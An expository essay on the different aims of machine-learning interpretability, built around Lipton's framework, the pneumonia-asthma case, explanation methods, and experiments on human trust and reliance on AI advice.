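# The different aims of interpretability in machine learning: trust, causality, transferability and informativeness

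## Why one word covers several aims

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which someone can understand a model or its output, but people agree on little beyond that. Doctors, regulators, engineers and scientists have all asked for interpretable models for different reasons: to have grounds for trusting a prediction, to find clues to what causes a disease, to get some assurance that a model will still work in another hospital, or to get more information than a bare prediction gives. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016, revised for a journal in 2018), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton separated these purposes and argued that the word stands for several ideas.

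Lipton had in mind supervised learning, the usual way to build a predictive model. A developer collects examples that pair an input with a known answer, such as a CT scan with a diagnosis. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the outputs on these examples are close to the answers. A model could achieve this by memorising the examples, so the developer sets aside a random share of them before training and scores the finished model on those. The score on this held-out data, called the test score, is the standard measure of how good the model is. Computing it requires only the model's predictions and the correct answers.

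A model can score well on a test even if it has learned the wrong rule. The 2018 version gives a toy example in which the only orange objects in a collection of pictures are basketballs, so a classifier may learn to label anything orange a basketball. It will also do well on the held-out pictures because they come from the same collection.

Lipton starts from the idea that people who ask for an interpretation when they already have a test score probably care about something the score does not measure. Sometimes nobody knows how to express that aim as a formula. A company that automates hiring, for example, wants productive staff but also wants its decisions to be legal and ethical, and developers have no function for ethics that they could train a model to optimize. In other cases, people use the model in conditions that differ from those in its training data. A request for an interpretation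 does not always reflect a purpose, since someone may ask out of habit. Lipton complained that much of the research literature did roughly this, calling models interpretable without saying what the interpretation was for.

He found five aims, which he calls "desiderata", in that literature. The first is trust, where someone wants grounds for confidence in a model's accuracy, in its behaviour under real conditions or in the wisdom of handing a decision over to it. The second is causality, where researchers hope that a model's associations will reveal causes in the world, or at least suggest hypotheses for an experiment. The third is transferability, which concerns whether the model will keep working when conditions differ from those of the training data, including conditions changed by the model's own use. The fourth is informativeness, which means that the model gives a human decision-maker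 useful information beyond its output. The fifth is fair and ethical decision-making, where people want to check that automated decisions meet ethical standards.

### The pneumonia study

Lipton's example for transferability comes from a medical project of the 1990s. Researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home, which costs far less and is safer for low-risk patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets. Rich Caruana had worked on the original study.

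*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes that dataset. It covers 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals between July 1987 and December 1988. For each patient, it records 46 findings, including age, asthma and other illnesses, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray results, as well as whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% (1,542 people) did. The researchers compared eight methods, training them on 9,847 patients and testing them on the remaining 4,352. The three relevant here are logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and turns the sum into a probability; a neural network with about 600 weights; and a program that learned if-then rules.

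The neural networks were the most accurate models, but the size of their lead depends on the dataset. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. Those figures apparently come from the project's second, smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, which Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) describe in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*. On the larger dataset of 14,199 patients, the neural network's lead over logistic regression was only about 0.02. The 1997 comparison instead measured the share of patients predicted to survive who in fact died, and all eight methods came within one percentage point of each other.

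The rule learner produced a rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Anyone with medical training would expect the opposite. People could see the rule and object to it because the model consisted of readable rules.

Caruana and colleagues attribute the lower risk for asthmatics to the care these patients received. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real, but it was a dangerous guide to who could safely stay at home, because an asthmatic at home does not get intensive care. This danger could not show up in the test score, because the held-out patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so a model that lowered the risk for asthma scored better on them.

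The researchers had foreseen the general problem, though not this instance of it. Their data covered only hospital patients, and the 1997 study states that its use for admission decisions assumes that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption fails for asthma. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), who built the rule-based models, make the same assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* and name it as a limitation.

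The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because the researchers worried about problems in the networks that they had not spotted. They could correct the asthma pattern in either kind of model, by changing one weight in the logistic regression or, for example, by retraining a neural network without the asthma finding. But perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and also came out as low-risk, and nobody could inspect the network to find out.

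For their reanalysis Caruana and colleagues used a type of model that aims to be accurate and readable together, a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions. It computes a risk score

S = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and converts the score into a probability of death, p = 1/(1 + e^(−S)). Here β₀ is a constant that sets the average risk, each fⱼ is a curve for a single finding, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of findings. The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, 46 single and 10 paired, and a doctor can look at each as a graph. The curve for age, for instance, runs from about −0.25 below the age of 50 to about +0.35 from 85 upwards. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a strong method that combines many decision trees.

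The asthma pattern appeared again as a term that lowers the predicted risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which was suspicious and possibly happened for the same reason. The original project had readable models but recognised neither of these two problems, so being able to read a model helps only to the extent that the reader notices what is wrong.

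The asthma rule appears in neither the 1997 study nor the paper by Ambrosino and colleagues, so the only source for it is the later account by Caruana and colleagues. The pattern itself is secure, because the 2015 model found it again in the 14,199 patients. Intensive care is by far the most likely explanation, but it is less certain than the pattern, since the 46 findings include nothing about treatment and the 2015 paper doesn't say how many asthmatics were in intensive care. Lipton stated the explanation as fact in 2016 but added "Presumably" in the 2018 version.

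People could bring different questions to the asthma graph. A doctor may want to know whether to rely on the model's estimates. A medical researcher may wonder whether asthma protects against death from pneumonia, though Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of their graphs causally. A hospital that plans to use the model for admissions needs to know whether it will remain accurate in that setting, which is why Lipton discusses the case under transferability. Somebody else may only want to learn about the data. The heart rate graph had such an odd shape that the researchers investigated and found no patient with a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the database stored normal readings as zero. An explanation can satisfy one of these people and fail another because each aim has its own success condition, meaning what must be true for the explanation to serve that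 aim.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton sorts the means of making a model interpretable, which are separate from the aims, into transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency is a property of the model itself, meaning that a person can follow how it works. A post-hoc explanation is information drawn from the model after training, and it need not show how the model works.

Simulatability is one of three forms of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time. One logistic regression in the pneumonia project needed nine findings and ten parameters, and the researchers drafted a version of it for use on paper. But the rule-based models averaged 204 rules each, and the largest contained 1,040 conditions, which is more than the number of weights in the neural network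 and too many for anyone to keep in mind at once. This supports Lipton's remark that rule lists, decision trees and linear models are not inherently interpretable, since any of them can grow too large to follow.

Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and calculation should make sense on its own, as the asthma rule did to people who had not studied the other rules. Such interpretations are fragile, though. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. Interpreting the pneumonia rules one at a time also had a limitation. The program settled conflicts between rules by a weighted vote, so a single rule did not determine the prediction for any patient whom other rules also covered.

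Algorithmic transparency, the remaining form, concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Deep neural networks have no such guarantee.

Post-hoc explanations are more varied. Some are text, written by a second model that learns to explain the first model's choices. Lipton describes one such system, which learned from explanations by human players of a game, and points out that its sentences might sound right without describing the actual decisions. Others are visualisations, such as a flat map that places inputs close together when the network represents them in similar ways. Local explanations account only for the model's behaviour around a single input. Explanations by example present the cases that the model treats as most similar to the one in hand, much as a doctor cites case studies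 to support a treatment.

Much of the research since has focused on a handful of methods. Saliency maps, LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction. Probes and sparse autoencoders are used to study a neural network's internal activations.

- A saliency map highlights the parts of an image to which the output is most sensitive. The usual recipe takes the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel, that is, how fast the output changes as the pixel changes. It holds only for that exact image, and changing one pixel may produce a very different map.
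- LIME makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, with the closest copies counting most. The weights of the small model are the explanation. Lipton objected in the 2018 version that for models with a usable gradient it is unclear what LIME offers beyond a noisy estimate of it.
- SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. A feature's share is the average change in the output when that feature joins the others, taken over every order in which the features could join. The shares add up to the difference between this prediction and an average one.
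- A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains on a network's internal activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the information is present in the activations. Whether the network makes any use of it is a further question.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first as a sum of a few patterns from a large stock. Researchers then try to name each pattern by looking at the inputs that set it off. They call these patterns "features" too, a different sense of the word from the input features above.

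### Linear models against deep networks

Lipton examined the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. He tested it against each meaning of "interpretable" and found that it is true for some meanings and false for others.

Linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, because their training is well understood and that of deep networks is not. Simulatability depends on size, so a linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to work through by hand than a compact neural network. A deep network can even be more decomposable than a linear model of the same accuracy. The linear model often needs inputs that engineers have repeatedly combined and transformed, and a weight on such an input means little. The deep network usually takes raw or lightly processed data, so its inputs are easier to understand. Lipton cites his own work on clinical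 records, where linear models came near the accuracy of a neural network only by giving up decomposability.

Deep networks also have the advantage for some post-hoc explanations, because they learn rich internal representations that researchers can plot, put into words or sort into groups. Linear models have taught scientists more about the natural world, though Lipton knew of no theoretical reason why that had to be so.

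The dispute therefore has no general answer. Two people can disagree about which of two models is more interpretable and both be right, if one is thinking of the training procedure and the other of the inputs. This is why Lipton wanted any claim of interpretability to come with a definition.

### From supervised models to language models

Lipton deliberately limited his discussion to supervised learning, because the claim about linear models belonged there and he thought a wider scope would blur the question. Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Developers first train these models to predict the next piece of a text, then tune them further, often by reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal strengthens the model's better answers. Lipton had already noted that reinforcement learning still depends on a well-defined numerical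 objective, so it does not remove the difficulty of purposes that nobody can write down.

The gap between score and purpose is, if anything, wider for language models. The pneumonia models at least predicted death, which is close to what an admitting doctor wants to know. Predicting the next word is very different from giving medical advice or writing working code, which people ask chatbots to do. Language models also write explanations of their own answers when a user asks. These are text explanations in Lipton's sense, and they raise the same doubt he had about the game-playing system, that a fluent account of a decision may have little to do with how the model reached it.

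## Trust: what is trusted, and on what grounds

Lipton found papers that called interpretability a prerequisite for trust without defining trust. He considered four things it may mean. The first is confidence that a model is accurate. The second is feeling at ease with a model because one understands it, even if the understanding serves no other purpose. The third is confidence that the model will perform well on the real task when that differs from the training task. The fourth is willingness to hand over control. These readings call for different evidence, and some do not require an explanation.

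Trust in the sense of feeling at ease with a model is the easiest kind to achieve and the least useful, because a well-designed screen or a fluent explanation can produce it regardless of how good the model is. This may satisfy a company that wants customers to adopt its product, but a patient has no reason to be satisfied with it.

Lipton illustrates confidence in the real task with models that forecast crime to help police decide where to send officers. A police department may have good reason to trust that the forecasts are accurate, but they may not account for racial bias in the training data, or for the model's part in a cycle in which heavy policing of a neighbourhood leads to more imprisonment there. An explanation might expose such a problem, but only to someone who has already decided that the model should do more than predict accurately.

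### Accuracy and the record of reliability

Lipton argues that if trust is simply confidence that a model performs well, then a sufficiently accurate model is demonstrably trustworthy. Interpretability would then have no purpose, because the test score already provides that confidence.

The argument works only if overall accuracy is the figure the user needs. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right half the time, no better than chance. Suppose the model scores loan applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed. It is right for 90% of the salaried applicants and 10% of the self-employed, so its overall accuracy is 50%. A loan officer who learns of this pattern can rely on the model for salaried applicants and ignore it for the others, even though neither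 the model nor its accuracy has changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on access to the patterns that separate its correct cases from its incorrect ones.

This weakens Lipton's argument but doesn't quite defeat it. The loan officer could have found the same pattern by splitting the test results by type of employment. Jacovi and colleagues also mention calibrated probabilities, where the model gives a confidence with each answer, and answers given with 80% confidence, for instance, are right 80% of the time. Both methods require only predictions and correct answers, so a finer score can often reveal patterns that an overall score misses. Explanations become useful when nobody has thought to split the results by the feature that matters, or when there are too few known answers to do so.

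Some philosophers go further and hold that a good record is enough. Alex John London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that medicine often relies on treatments whose workings nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. In his view, carefully checking a system's accuracy matters more than explaining its reasoning. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, similarly argue that a doctor can be justified in believing an opaque system's results if the process that produces them is reliable. Validation, robustness tests, a history of successful use and expert knowledge can all provide evidence of that reliability. They add that a reliable result does not settle whether the doctor should act on it.

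Older research on automation gives this view some support. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem of people trusting machines too much or too little back to the computer-based decision aids of the 1980s. It describes a 2008 experiment in which Wang and colleagues studied an aid for telling friend from foe in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted it and relied on it more than people who did not. But such information doesn't always change behaviour. In a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke, information about an expert system improved people's judgement of its reliability but did little to make them take its advice.

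The comparison with drugs is helpful, but a clinical trial usually provides stronger evidence than a test score. A trial measures what happens to patients who are given the drug, while a test score only measures agreement with recorded answers. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust in a record as trust in the evaluation. They say it is justified only if the test cases are correctly labelled and representative of future cases, conditions stay roughly the same, and the measure captures what the user wants from the model. The pneumonia model had an excellent score on hospital patients, but that score was a poor basis for deciding who could stay at home.

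A record of reliability is enough grounds for trusting a model on the task and under the conditions the record covers. Relying on the model beyond them requires further evidence, preferably a new test. An explanation can suggest what to test, but it cannot replace testing.

### The handover test

Lipton judges whether people can hand control to a model by which cases it gets right as well as how many. If the model makes mistakes where people also make them, and is usually accurate where people are, handing over control is not expected to make results worse. If it makes mistakes on cases that people get right, human supervision may always have an advantage.

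Suppose a doctor and a model each diagnose 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and there are only two possible diagnoses. Let o be the share of patients whom both get wrong, which can range from 0 to 0.10. Only the doctor is right about a share of 0.10 − o, and only the model is right about another 0.10 − o, so they disagree about 2(0.10 − o) of the patients.

If the doctor and the model make errors on exactly the same patients, o is 0.10 and they never disagree. Handing over to the model then changes no diagnosis, so it leaves no patient worse off, however serious the individual errors are. If their errors never coincide, o is 0 and they disagree about 20 patients. The model alone still gets 90 right, so handing over does not reduce average accuracy. But ten patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly now get a wrong diagnosis, while ten whom the doctor would have misdiagnosed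 get a correct one. This does net harm if errors are more dangerous for the first ten. Handing over also misses a possible gain in accuracy, because a supervisor who could always tell which of the two was right would diagnose all 100 patients correctly.

Few supervisors are that good. Let q be the chance that the supervisor sides with the correct party when doctor and model disagree. Then

accuracy = 0.90 + 2(0.10 − o)(q − 0.5)

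Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 90% of the time, and a supervisor chooses between their answers when they disagree. A supervisor who chooses by tossing a coin is also right 90% of the time, however often the doctor and the model are both wrong. A supervisor who always chooses correctly is wrong only when both are wrong. If their errors are statistically independent, this happens in 1% of cases, so the supervisor can be right at most 99% of the time, and one who chooses correctly in three disagreements out of four is right 94.5% of the time. A supervisor who usually picks the wrong answer does worse than the doctor or the model alone.

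The overlap in mistakes that makes it safe to hand decisions over to a model therefore also removes the benefit of working with it. By Lipton's test, a model that repeats all of the doctor's mistakes deserves more trust than an equally accurate model that repeats none of them, even though the doctor would learn nothing from the first model and could learn a lot from the second. The test is sound for deciding whether to let a model work alone, but it is the wrong test for choosing a model to advise the doctor.

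Before handing over, a hospital can measure the overlap without any explanations by giving doctor and model the same patients with known diagnoses. In joint work, the gain depends on q, the ability to tell who is right in a particular case, and a good explanation could improve q.

### Warranted trust

People can also trust a model for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust separates good reasons from bad ones, and it starts with vulnerability. A person trusts a model only if relying on it could lead to something undesirable and the person knows this. A loan officer who uses a credit score is vulnerable because the applicant may default. Trust requires risk, so asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. Jacovi and colleagues looked at seven datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language models. Only two or three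 involved both enough work for people to depend on the model and serious enough consequences if it was wrong.

The next element is an explicit contract, which states what the person trusts the model to do. It may concern accuracy, privacy, equal treatment or resistance to attack. In the formal definition, a person trusts a model to keep a contract if they believe it can do so and accept vulnerability to its actions. The model is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it really can keep it. Lipton's police department can trust its forecasts under a contract about accuracy but distrust them under one about race.

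Writing the contract down does not solve Lipton's original problem that some purposes are hard to formulate. Jacovi and colleagues concede this for fairness, which has several formal measures. Each measure covers a different aspect of what society means by fairness, and no model can satisfy them all. But people can at least see what they disagree about when the contract is explicit.

Trust in a model is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes the trust and a change in trustworthiness would change it. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because its interface is polished. The user will often be right, since developers with large budgets tend to build both better models and better-looking interfaces. The trust is still unwarranted, because damage to the model's predictions would change neither the interface nor the trust. Ghassemi and colleagues, whom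 Jacovi and colleagues cite, describe a real case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

The definition suggests an experiment in which the researcher measures how much people trust the model, makes the model better or worse, for instance by handicapping it or by replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures trust again. The change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. The result also depends on when the researcher takes the second measurement, a problem that Jacovi and colleagues do not discuss. People who trust a model for its long record will keep trusting it after a hidden handicap until they have seen enough errors. A researcher who measures too early would count this well-founded trust as unwarranted.

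Warranted trust can have intrinsic or extrinsic causes. The cause is intrinsic if the user understands how the model actually reasons and this matches the user's idea of good reasoning. An explanation can produce such trust only if it is faithful, meaning that it closely matches what produced the output. Faithfulness alone is not enough, because a layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether the steps are sensible. But the user doesn't need to understand everything. Someone who knows that the number of commas in a text should not affect a decision can check just that.

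Extrinsic causes of trust lie in the model's behaviour. A doctor may earn trust intrinsically, by citing respectable studies, or extrinsically, through a long record of correct diagnoses. A model's record can come from test sets or from cases met in use, and an expert's endorsement can substitute for this record. A test set can also target a particular contract, for example by comparing performance on people of different races. Jacovi and colleagues thus accept reliability as one legitimate basis for trust.

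To serve this aim, an explanation must help the user foresee when the model will keep the contract and when it will break it. A user can sometimes do this without fully understanding the model, as the comma example shows. But a user may also follow the model's every step and still be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones. Plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people, does not help by itself. An explanation that makes correct and incorrect answers equally convincing raises trust without helping the user tell them apart.

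For a contract about accuracy, researchers can observe foresight in people's reliance, which means acting on a model's output as distinct from saying that one trusts it. Let a be the model's accuracy, A the share of its correct answers that people accept, and R the share of its wrong answers that people replace with the correct one. The accuracy of person and model together is

team accuracy = a·A + (1 − a)·R

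The team beats the model alone only if (1 − a)·R is greater than a·(1 − A), where a is the model's accuracy, A is the share of its correct answers that people accept, and R is the share of its wrong answers that they repair. In other words, people must repair more answers than they spoil. If the model is right 60% of the time, a person who rejects one in ten of its correct answers improves on it by repairing more than 15% of the wrong ones. If the model is right 95% of the time, a person who rejects one in twenty of its correct answers has to repair 19 out of every 20 wrong ones just to match it. People who supervise better models therefore need to be much better at predicting when the model will be wrong, and an explanation that was good enough for a weak model may be useless for a strong one.

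### Experiments before 2025

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments with 3,800 participants in all. People estimated the prices of New York apartments using a linear model with either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at anticipating its predictions, so that version was the most simulatable in Lipton's terms. But they did not follow the model more when doing so would have helped them. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because the extra numbers distracted them.

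Jacovi and colleagues propose simulatability as one indirect sign that people can anticipate what a model will do. The apartment experiments show the weakness of that proposal. Trust depends on knowing whether a model's output will be right, and people can predict the output without knowing that.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that a team could be more accurate than either alone. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Teams were more accurate than either member alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. They made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was correct, so in the notation above, A rose, R fell, and the two effects cancelled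 out.

In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) deliberately misled people about a model for bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the participants, who were domain experts, considered unacceptable. Some participants saw explanations that closely reproduced the model's predictions but replaced race and gender with acceptable features correlated with them. These participants were much more willing to trust the model than those whose explanations showed race and gender. Because the model was the same in both cases, the misleading explanations increased trust without making the model more trustworthy, and the extra trust was unwarranted by Jacovi and colleagues' definition.

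All three experiments used models that are simple by today's standards, and none involved explanations written by a modern language model. They still established that explanations can raise acceptance without improving judgement.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 90 studies from 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, which means that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the differences in trust.

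The correlation varied widely between studies, and an estimated 78% of that variation goes beyond chance (the I² statistic). Given the reported spread of the underlying effects (τ² = 0.009), the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.37, so in some settings explanations may make almost no difference to trust.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. Atf and Lewis call the same correlation "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. They print two different test statistics for it, 17.126 and 7.68, and the smaller one does not fit the confidence interval beside it. Their selection rules required usable statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies as having measured trust through qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. They do not rate the quality of the individual studies, so a reader can't tell whether the better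 studies agree with the average.

Even a perfectly measured average correlation between explanations and trust would be little evidence of whether that trust is warranted, because a good explanation of a bad model should make people trust it less. If researchers tested perfect explanations on an equal mix of good and bad models, trust would rise for some and fall for others, and the correlation might well be zero. Neither a weak correlation nor a strong one would therefore prove whether explanations work.

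Experiments that record people's decisions are more informative. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation by showing them one at a time. They asked 27 people to solve up to 16 visual puzzles each, working out the missing panel of a pattern, and paid them according to how many they got right. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation, either a heatmap of the image or a text by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and could change their answer again.

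Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when the AI's answer appeared. After the explanation it was 48.8%, a difference well within chance. Confidence hardly moved when the answer appeared (3.66 before and 3.61 after) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. People felt surer without being right more often, which is a measurable form of the feeling of ease Lipton describes. Extra time may account for some of the increase, because the explanation always came last and no group took a third look at the puzzle without one.

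The participants could also have expected to score far above 49% by always copying the AI's answer, since Cohen and colleagues had told them that it was right about 76% of the time. Explanations did not eliminate their reluctance to follow the AI. The more confident people were before seeing its answer, the less likely they were to switch to it, with each extra point of confidence lowering the odds by about 42%.

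In a further experiment with the same kind of puzzle, Cohen and colleagues divided 100 people into five groups of 20 and chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six out of ten. The group without help scored 24.6%. The four groups that saw the AI's answer, with or without additional information, scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. The group that saw the language model's explanations had the lowest rate of repaired errors, and the group that saw probabilities for each possible answer had the highest, but this difference was not quite significant either. Different AI systems supplied the answers in different groups, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

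The result was very different when 80 other people answered LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, the probabilities and one set of explanations, and its accuracy was again fixed at 60%. Cohen and colleagues took another set of explanations, written by human experts, from the study by Bansal and colleagues.

| Task and type of support | Correct AI answers accepted (A) | Wrong AI answers repaired (R) | Team accuracy |
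|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | about 57% |
| Puzzles, probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT, AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People who saw the language model's explanations accepted more of the correct answers and fixed more of the wrong ones. This is the pattern we would expect if the explanations gave people foresight, and it is the strongest result in favour of explanations among these experiments. They were also the only LSAT group that did better than the AI would have done alone, though they still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

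It is less clear why the explanations helped here. Readers can check a verbal argument against the wording of a question, which is harder to do with a verbal description of a visual pattern. But the experts' explanations were also verbal arguments, and they helped far less. The groups had only 20 members each. None of them answered the questions without the AI, so we don't know how well they would have done alone. Cohen and colleagues also print identical test statistics for the repair of errors and for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake. The gap of 24 percentage points between explanation and bare answer is large enough to take seriously, but the study needs repeating with more people.

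On the LSAT questions, participants' trust ratings did not differ significantly between groups, even though accuracy was 72.5% with the language model's explanations and 47.0% with probabilities. Trust averaged 4.45 out of 5 with the explanations and 4.00 with probabilities.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in fact-checking. Each of the 208 participants saw eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. A small language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, had judged each claim true or false and given its certainty as a percentage. Participants could open two documents that the verdict was based on, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and a control group got only a sentence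 repeating the verdict and the percentage.

Participants used the verdict in 73% of cases when it was correct and in 36% when it was wrong, so they could often tell the difference. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on this ability. Participants used wrong verdicts in 39% of cases with explanations of the verdict, 32% with explanations of uncertainty and 36% in the control group, differences compatible with chance. Explanations also did not affect how confident people were in their decisions or how much they said they trusted the system.

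Fewer people opened both documents for every claim when they were given explanations (55% and 57% in the two groups, compared with 83% in the control group). Across all groups, people said they had used the documents in about 68% of their decisions, more often than anything else on the screen. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence made up for the lack of an explanation. Their experiment therefore shows that an explanation adds little for people who can easily check the evidence themselves, but it provides less evidence about people who can't.

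Warren and colleagues had balanced the claims so that correct and wrong verdicts came with high certainty equally often, so the certainty figure gave no information about whether a verdict was right. Participants still used 63% of the verdicts with high certainty and only 47% of those with low certainty. This behaviour would have been justified if the figures had been calibrated probabilities, but they were not, and participants had no way of knowing that.

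Results from other recent experiments are just as mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. The studies tested various ways of improving it, including explanations. Seven reported a positive effect, five a negative one and six no clear effect. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or loan officers working in their own field. The review also found that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance.

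### An unsettled measure

The fact-checking study shows how loosely trust is still measured. Warren and colleagues asked participants to agree or disagree with ten statements, adapted from a questionnaire that McKnight and colleagues designed in 2002 for customers of a website. In the January 2026 version, they call the result a trust score. Sun, one of the co-authors, reprints the study with the same participants and numbers in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), submitted in July, but calls the score "subjective reliance".

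The definitions also changed. In January, trust meant the willingness or intent to rely on a system. In the thesis, the same phrase, cited to the same source, defines reliance, while trust means a willingness to give the benefit of the doubt. Neither "trust" nor "reliance" fits all ten statements. Some are about relying on the system, such as whether one would feel comfortable acting on its information. Others are about whether the system is honest or its developers had good intentions, and a person could agree with those and still never use the system.

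Under either name, the score's reported correlations with behaviour are inconsistent. Across all 208 participants, people with higher scores used the AI's verdicts more often (a correlation of 0.425), but within each of the three groups they used them less often (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). A combined correlation can have the opposite sign to the correlations within groups only if the groups' averages are far apart. Here, average use of the verdicts ranged only from 52% to 58%. Differences between the groups account for less than 2% of the variation in use, far too little to turn three negative correlations into a clearly positive one. The four figures cannot all be right, and the thesis repeats them unchanged. Perhaps someone reversed a scale in one of the analyses. Until this is resolved, the study cannot show whether people who said they trusted the system were more or less likely to follow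 it.

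## Causality in the world: reading a model to learn what causes what

Causality, the second of the aims Lipton identified, matters to researchers who care less about a model's predictions than about what they can learn from it about nature. His examples are the strong associations that a simple regression might reveal between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Both are causal, but training a predictive model does not ensure that the associations it learns are. The link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia data, for instance, most likely arose because patients with asthma received better care.

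What counts as success depends on whether the researcher wants a hypothesis or a conclusion about causes. A hypothesis only has to be worth testing, so a model helps if its suggestions are right more often than those the researcher would have had without it. A conclusion needs an experiment, or assumptions about how the data were generated that are strong enough to replace one.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

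The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Association concerns what to expect of Y after observing that X has the value x, written P(Y | X = x). Intervention concerns what to expect of Y after setting X to x from outside, written P(Y | do(X = x)). Counterfactuals concern what Y would have been, in a case that has already happened, if X had been different. In general, data that are enough to answer questions at one level are not enough to answer questions at the next.

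Lipton's flu example, in which the weight on vaccination can change sign, shows the difference between the first two levels. The following invented figures for 2,000 people produce this change of sign.

| Caught flu | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Young people | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 72 of 1,000 (7.2%) |

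Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups, but vaccinated people still catch flu more often overall because most of them are old. Age is a confounder, meaning that it affects both vaccination and flu risk. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature gives it a weight of +1.2 percentage points, but the weight becomes −6 points if the model also includes age. Both models are small enough to read at a glance, and both describe the data correctly.

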